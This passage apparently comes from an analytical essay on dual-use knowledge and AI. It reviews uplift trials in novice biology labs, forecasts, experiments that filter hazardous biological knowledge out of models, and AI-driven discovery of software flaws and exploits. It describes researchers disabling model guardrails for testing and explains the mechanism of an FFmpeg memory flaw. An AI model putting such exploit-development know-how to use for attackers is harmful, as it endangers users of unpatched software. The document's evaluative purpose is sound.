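In *The Dual Frontier*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) studied all fields of science, using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They measured how many citations separated each paper from a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to a later patent, usually two to four steps away. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

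The 80 per cent figure may overstate transfer, because the number of papers linked by citation grows quickly with each step. If ten later papers cite each paper, four steps can reach 10,000 papers, and some patent probably cites at least one of them even if the original idea contributed nothing. People also cite work for background or out of courtesy. The NIH figure of about half is better evidence of transfer, since it relies on much closer links and a stated purpose for each grant.

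None of these studies measures harmful uses. Inventors apply for patents to profit from something useful, and a drug that treats a second disease provides another benefit. Weapons programmes mostly keep their methods secret, and criminals have no reason to publish theirs. The patent studies show that results from ordinary research often serve purposes their funders didn't choose. To estimate what share of those purposes is harmful, researchers would need a comparable record of misuses and the papers they drew on, which is hard to compile because people who misuse a paper rarely cite it.

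## Trials of whether AI-supplied knowledge lets people do more

Research visits seem to have spread nuclear skills better than Khan's documents did, perhaps because a visiting scientist can ask an experienced colleague why an experiment failed. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, falls somewhere between a document and a colleague. It supplies text, but it can also answer questions about the user's own failed attempt.

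By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. A beginner could therefore get better written answers from o3 than from most experts, but it was unclear whether those answers would let the beginner do anything new.

### How an uplift trial works

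In a typical trial, chance decides which volunteers can use AI models as well as the internet and which, the control group, can use only the internet. If the outcome is success or failure, a common measure of uplift is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means that AI doubled the success rate.

The control group can still use search engines, online textbooks and videos, so these trials measure what AI adds to understanding that is already public. That understanding could be useful even if the ratio were 1.

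In laboratory trials, volunteers work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. They usually get a working laboratory and all the materials, so the trial does not test whether they could acquire these in secret. Researchers also often switch off some of the models' guardrails to learn what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that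 normally block hazardous requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and measuring genetic material. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core workflow. The staff set goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training, and participants had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

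Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core workflow. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The partial results look better for AI. AI users had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059), and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on many outcomes, so one result at this level isn't very surprising. The pattern across the four tasks that followed the measuring exercise is more persuasive. Hong and colleagues divided these tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

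So AI seems to have helped people start and get further, without helping more of them finish in the time they had.

### What nine successes can rule out

There were only nine completions in total, so two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by roughly three-quarters to more than doubling it.

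Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than occurred, assuming rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is much more informative about absolute success rates. If 27 per cent of novices with AI could complete the workflow, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. The trial is therefore very strong evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable even a quarter of beginners to do this work within eight weeks. The models may still have doubled a small chance of success, which could matter to a security official.

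Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85 per cent probability of some benefit. A modest benefit is probably the best single guess, though they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it applies to separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

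### Why computer-based tasks gave a different answer

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a far larger effect. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI models from the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of tasks. Scale AI, a company involved in the study, says that the longest tasks took up to 13 hours and that novices with AI beat specialists on several of the tests.

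*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, so the larger multiple presumably comes from the study's statistical model. The critique also finds the results noisiest on the one task that directly tested dual-use ability. Still, even a threefold gain is far larger than any found in the laboratory trial.

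An earlier laboratory pilot does little to explain the difference. In the pilot, which Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in December 2025, employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists five people in each group. The results favoured AI, but with groups that small, one unusually careful volunteer could have produced them.

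The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. Someone working at the bench has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they look healthy, which solving a written problem doesn't require. Iran's technicians had a similar problem when traces of sweat unbalanced their centrifuges. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn such skills better by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, people using AI also became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

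However, tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' study involved no laboratory work, yet novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. The novices failed to get some of what the models could supply, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. In the laboratory trial, heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed with the cells.

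The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They looked at how participants chose which pieces to join and how to join them, a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose correctly, but only 12 went on to finish the task. This looked like strong evidence that the rest had failed because they lacked manual skill.

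But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and that four more used a wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 17 of them still failed. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or about 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. People who got the plan right may also have been more careful, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

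If many participants had the wrong plan, they lacked understanding as well as skill, and the trial partly measured the effect of unreliable advice. Otherwise, under the scarcest-ingredient model, the result would suggest that they lacked skill and that better understanding would have added little.

Biologists also disagree about how long the missing skills take to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to refer to very different abilities. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection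 than people assume.

The trial supports the first part of this argument. More than half of the control group kept human cells alive without a teacher, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The claim about misuse is harder to assess. Only about 6 per cent of all participants completed three simplified tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, and a real project would involve more steps and no one to supply the materials. But the participants had only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined group could take much longer.

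### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the laboratory trial's results, made before anyone knew them. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
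|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it was at first, but with 17 virologists the difference could also be chance. Forecasters as a whole expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. They more clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed.

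Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimate. That seems reasonable, since some of the risk comes from accidents and from experts who don't need the help, and a novice with better skills would still need materials and a motive. But these estimates are opinions about a very rare event and can't confirm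 that laboratory uplift raises the risk at all.

The forecasters predicted that if the trial were actually repeated with newer models, 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the models' mistakes.

### Whether help to experts matters more

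Some people think that AI help to experts is a greater danger than help to beginners. A beginner whose chance of success rises from 5 to 7 per cent will still almost certainly fail, while a trained biologist who lacks only one piece of know-how may be much closer to causing harm.

The objection is right if AI gives everyone a similar boost, but wrong if it mostly lifts beginners towards the experts' level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 novices want to cause an outbreak and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, while ten experts want the same and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. We should expect 0.01 successes from the novices and 0.1 from the experts. If AI doubles everyone's chances, nearly all of the added danger comes from the experts. If AI instead makes each novice a hundred times more likely to succeed, the expected successes from novices rise to 1, and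 novices become the larger danger.

Experts seem to benefit from AI on written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, who answered questions about biological threats. With AI, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer result from a virology protocol trial in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card describes a developer's tests of a new model). Biologists with doctoral-level training scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. But graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

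No one appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of whether AI helps experts, and running one would be difficult. Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people in each group, and few universities could spare 150 virologists for eight weeks. Experts would also find most harmless tasks easy, so AI could hardly raise their success rate. The main concern is whether AI would help them do something they couldn't do before, but that might take months, and nobody could safely test it with a dangerous agent. Many scientists also use AI routinely, so a control group would have to give up a tool they rely on.

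Developers ask experts to judge how much a model helps. For Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, specialists developed harmful scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The scores are a rough guide at best, because there were so few raters and they disagreed so much.

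In one Anthropic exercise, five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist's plan beat one of the specialists' on every measure. Five cases are few, but they suggest that AI can narrow the gap between experts in neighbouring fields. It may help complete beginners less, because Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

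### How results have changed with newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The main controlled trials show how their effect on people has changed.

| Trial | People | Work | AI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students | Written | GPT-4 | Small gain, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | A reasoning model | Favoured AI, too few people to tell |
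| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | Mid-2025 models | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based | Mid-2025 models | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Doctoral-level biologists | Written | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

Trials of written and computer-based work found no detectable uplift in 2024 but clear uplift in 2026, for both novices and experts. The tasks and scoring differed, so the table can't be used to estimate a growth rate, but uplift has fairly clearly increased. The evidence on laboratory work has hardly changed, because no one appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

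There are signs that newer models would help participants more in such a trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Hong's participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. On a virology test that includes images, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it applies the corresponding safeguards as though the model could. Anthropic concluded that the model can't replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind.

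Two months later Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below Anthropic's threshold for replacing specialists, but complains that nobody has said what score would cross it. The estimates of time saved also lack a control group, so they reflect graders' beliefs about uplift rather than measuring it.

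Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans for a dangerous biological task with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The plans' scores did not differ significantly between the models, and Reflection concluded that neither gives novices meaningful help. The comparison doesn't show this, because two models that both help a lot could also get similar scores. Very low scores for both might support the conclusion, but 20 people, one of them a large outlier, are too few to settle much. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

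Current models may still lack some of the judgement that experimental work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI systems the records from 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on what the laboratory had decided. Another good scientist might have chosen differently, so the score probably understates the models' judgement. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. A user experienced enough to give such a hint would get more out of the same model than a beginner.

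## Experiments on separating harmful from useful knowledge in AI models

Uplift trials measure what people can do with an existing model. Some researchers instead train a model without the material they consider dangerous, or confine the effects of that material to a part of the model they can delete, and then test what else the model has lost. If a model can lose the harmful knowledge and keep the useful knowledge, the two are easier to separate than Nielsen's thesis suggests.

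To test whether harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, researchers train two AI models of the same design, leave some data out for one of them, and put the same questions to both. Any large difference in the scores probably comes from the missing data. This experiment can't be run on people, because nobody can forget a chosen topic on request or be educated twice, once with the topic and once without it. It is less certain how far the results apply to human understanding, since people and models may store what they learn quite differently.

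### A drug-discovery model with its objective reversed

An early demonstration made harmful and useful knowledge look inseparable. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a drug-design model whose scoring system normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. In 2022 they changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

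This case fits the dial argument almost exactly. To avoid poisons, the model had to predict which molecules were poisonous. Removing that ability would have made it useless for finding poisons, but also much worse at designing safe drugs.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence about weapons. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only a prediction. The presence of known agents on the list suggests that the search was heading in roughly the right direction, but not that the new structures would be as toxic as predicted, stable, or possible to make. A list of structures also doesn't provide the means of production, and Germany needed a secret factory to turn Schrader's discovery into a stockpile. The result supports the possibility claim but is very weak evidence of uplift.

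### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Evo 2 is an AI model trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its training data contained about nine trillion letters from all the main branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

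They then tested whether Evo 2's probabilities for mutated sequences correlated with laboratory measurements of how well the resulting proteins work. The model was competitive with the best protein models of its type on human and bacterial proteins, but they found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect people. When they tried to make the model produce such viral proteins, the output was "effectively random". A classifier built on Evo 2 still achieved state-of-the-art results on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

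AI models can still help design the kind of viruses that Evo 2's developers left in the training data. ScienceBlog reports that 16 AI-designed genomes, about 5.6 per cent of those tested, replicated and suppressed their target bacteria without harming unrelated strains.

Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how much of its weakness on human viruses comes from the data exclusion. Such a model might perform poorly on viral proteins anyway. Poor output also doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of a filtered biological model.

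Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made the missing comparison in a smaller family of models, which learn from protein sequences. They trained versions with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect and were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

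Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the average score on viral proteins by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231, so excluding viral proteins made almost no difference. On another test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model was 2.8 percentage points worse than its unfiltered counterpart on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the rest.

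The losses behind these averages varied by virus family. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the largest model's ability to rank mutations hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm.

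### Filtering what a language model reads

Removing a subject from a language model is harder, because relevant facts can appear in textbooks, news stories or exam questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with text about dual-use biology and some without it. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage.

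O'Brien and colleagues tested for harmful knowledge with questions about biology related to biological threats, which experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice tests were a poor measure because three other models could answer 32 per cent of the questions correctly from the options alone. The team dropped those questions and added a second format, in which the model never saw the options together and its answer was the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

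A simple ratio shows how much survived:

share surviving = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent on average. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the model's score fell from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent, so it kept about 58 per cent of its advantage over guessing. In the second format, the score fell from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, leaving no measurable advantage. The average on four general tests, which cover subjects such as history and everyday reasoning, fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

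The two formats may give different results because a model that sees all the options can rule some out using general knowledge of biology or patterns in the wording. If so, the second format better measures which facts the model had stored.

In one check, the filter caught 98 per cent of the documents it was looking for, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues had a second program review the flagged documents in the final stage of training, the general average was 57.9 per cent, while scores on harmful knowledge stayed close to those under the stricter filter. Some of the loss of useful knowledge therefore probably comes from bad sorting rather than from any deep link between the two kinds of knowledge.

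Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more finely, removing individual tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model reads) and leaving the rest of each document in place. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they targeted medical knowledge instead. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model, asked about bone cysts, called them "a type of bacteria". Filtering slightly lowered the largest model's scores in biology but not in other subjects.

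Filtering also worked better as the models grew. Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered one at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

All filters miss something, and a model can learn from even a few missed passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

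In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage from such misses. They kept the unwanted subject in the training data but reserved a small part of the network for it. When the model trained on a passage labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part could change. When it trained on a passage labelled as safe, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part's weights to zero.

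In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish after deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The knowledge left after the deletion was equivalent to training an ordinary model on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Apparently, once the part of the model reserved for Spanish had begun to specialise, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish was stored there too.

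A test on biology is more relevant than the one on English and Spanish, which are easy to tell apart. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of performance on other subjects, it was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. This is a proof of concept with a very small model, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text, not whether it could do anything with biology.

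Further training can restore some of the knowledge these methods remove, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that actively suppressing medical knowledge during training makes it harder to restore than filtering alone does.

| Experiment | What was removed | Effect on that subject | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brixi and colleagues | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | No correlation with measured effects of mutations | Competitive on human and bacterial proteins |
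| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Gain from a larger model fell from 0.196 to 0.071 | Gain of 0.232 became 0.231 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on dual-use biology | 43.0% to 35.4%, or 36.3% to 24.4% when options were hidden | 56.1% to 55.5% |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | Near chance on medical exam questions | Slightly worse in biology, unchanged in other subjects |
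| Shilov and colleagues | Biology in Wikipedia | Worse at predicting biology text | Equivalent to losing 5–6% of computing |

### Facts and deep understanding

Together these results are fairly strong evidence against a broad version of the inseparability thesis, which says that nobody could remove harmful knowledge from a model without ruining the rest of its knowledge. In each experiment, the researchers removed much of a model's knowledge of one subject with little damage to its knowledge of distant subjects.

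But Nielsen's thesis is about deep understanding, and most of what the filters removed is not deep in Deutsch's sense of having reach. Knowing the name of a particular viral mutation, for example, helps with few other problems. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because they come from a small share of the training documents. They contrast these facts with general tendencies such as rudeness, which other researchers have had trouble filtering out. The principles of genetics are more like those tendencies, because they appear in thousands of documents on medicine, farming and evolution. Nobody in these experiments tried to remove principles like these and keep the rest of biology.

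The damage also grows as the tested subjects get closer to what was removed. Rathi and Radford found damage in biology but not in history. Shilov and colleagues found that a stricter filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, removed more biology knowledge but also made the model worse at those subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlapped too much with the harmful questions. That was sensible for measuring the filter, but their scores for harmless knowledge therefore exclude the subjects where harmless and harmful knowledge overlap most.

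### When the useful application needs what was removed

Gene therapy is the clearest example of how useful and harmful knowledge are entangled. Zolgensma, which treats the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, relies on a modified virus. Nielsen objects to the exclusion of viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data partly because people designing such treatments need those viruses. The exclusion affects bacteriophage treatments for resistant infections less, because Evo 2's developers kept bacteriophages in the data.

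The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* has the same problem. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine" and several variants of a virus used in gene therapy. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives an example from drug design, where a model that can design antibodies to bind to an influenza protein can also be misused to help a virus bind to human cells.

None of the experiments separates the two uses in cases like these, and a better filter wouldn't help, because the same knowledge serves both. Shilov and colleagues instead suggest keeping two versions of a model, which their method produces in a single training run. Trusted researchers would use the full version and everyone else the reduced one. That may well be useful, but it limits who can use the knowledge without separating the harmful from the useful, so Nielsen's point still holds for these applications.

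How much this matters depends on how many beneficial uses need the dangerous knowledge. Judging variants of a breast-cancer gene evidently doesn't require it. A hospital that never works on viral treatments would lose little by using a filtered model, while a gene-therapy company might find the model useless. General averages don't show this difference because they give almost no weight to the few users who lose most.

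### Whether a strong model could work out what is missing

Removing a fact achieves little if a model can infer it from the rest of science. So far the evidence suggests that small models mostly can't. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some groups of viruses from training, performance dropped largely on the excluded families, and what the models had learned from the remaining viruses didn't make up for it. Training on bacteriophages didn't give Evo 2 any measurable grasp of proteins from human viruses either.

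Some knowledge did carry over from non-viral to viral proteins. Increasing model size still raised performance on viral proteins by 0.071 when the models had seen none in training, so about 36 per cent of the benefit of a larger model persisted. Extra training on non-viral proteins also closed part of the remaining gap. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and obey the same chemistry, so some transfer is to be expected.

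Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering mattered more as models grew, and so did Rathi and Radford. If larger models were better at filling gaps, it should have mattered less. However, both groups studied models that learn by predicting sequences or text, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and neither tested a model that works through a problem in many steps. The trend may therefore not hold for the models that outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions.

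*Deep Ignorance* also reports a result that gives a reason for doubt. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as readily as unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to understand biological text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. But a strong reasoner might need much less than that. The Livermore physicists needed only general physics and a library to design a bomb.

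How well filtering holds up probably differs between fields. Some knowledge, like the energy released by fission, follows from general principles, so a capable model may eventually work it out again after it is removed. Other knowledge, like the number of neutrons that fission releases, has to come from experiment. Much of virology also seems to depend on experiment, because evolution produced the details and nobody can derive them from chemistry alone. Filtering should therefore hold up better in virology than in physics, at least until models can run the missing experiments themselves.

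Researchers could test this by training a strong reasoning model on filtered data and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Both would answer harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, and the filtered model would have plenty of time to reason but no access to the missing material. No one appears to have published such a test, perhaps because training two large models is expensive. If the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one, that would be much better evidence for Nielsen's thesis than any of his historical examples, because it would show that general science can lead back to the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove.

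## What AI systems in use show about attack and defence

Until someone tests whether a strong model can work out what filtering removed, an AI company's account of how one of its models became good at attacking software can serve as a rough substitute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They call the abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say that the same improvements made the model much better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

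If that is right, the model gained a dangerous skill along with a useful one, though nobody was aiming for it. But this is a developer's description of its own training, it covers only Mythos Preview, and "not explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of writing about security in the training data. A little outside support comes from Epoch AI, a research group, which mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. We would expect two companies to reach similar levels if the skill comes with general ability, though both may also have trained for it.

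The two skills did not improve at the same rate, however. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. So for a time Anthropic had a model that was mostly useful to defenders.

### One flaw, two uses

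Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means that no slice owns the block. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so none of their slices gets that number. But someone can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and because the numbering starts at zero, the last slice is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, writes data outside the memory reserved for it, and crashes.

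Understanding this is enough for a programmer to make FFmpeg reject such frames or for an attacker to build one. Up to this point, both need exactly the same knowledge. The original mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Every human reviewer and automated test had missed it since.

After that, the programmer has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, release it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to develop the crash into an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine or steal data), then find vulnerable machines and get the exploit onto them unnoticed. Carlini and colleagues think that turning the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit would be hard, so in this case the understanding was more useful for repair. But defenders have to update every copy of the program, because an attacker can attack any copy they miss.

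Software also lacks some of the obstacles that have limited harm in other fields. An attacker needs no plutonium or cell cultures, and a model can test an idea on a computer in moments. The main obstacle has been a shortage of expert skill, which a model can partly supply. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They don't say how often this failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners. Still, the gain is much larger than novices showed in the laboratory trial.

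### Why repair may matter more than discovery

Defenders can't easily fix a flaw without revealing it to attackers. Once a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw. Attackers can then use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. Working out the flaw used to take skilled people days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

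Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster AI models can do this work. They gave Anthropic's models recent patches but no internet access, and counted an exploit only if it worked on the old version of the software. The results below are for Mythos Preview.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
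| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws with a full exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Usual delay in reaching users | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days to reach 90% of managed devices, forced restart on day 11 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight before any device on Microsoft's managed update schedule received the patch.

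They conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This goes beyond what the experiment showed, because security researchers had built the test system and switched off the public models' safeguards, and the Firefox test left out the protective layers that surround the engine in a real browser. An attacker would also have to choose and reach targets, though models are improving at this too. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when testers gave it access and directed it to attack.

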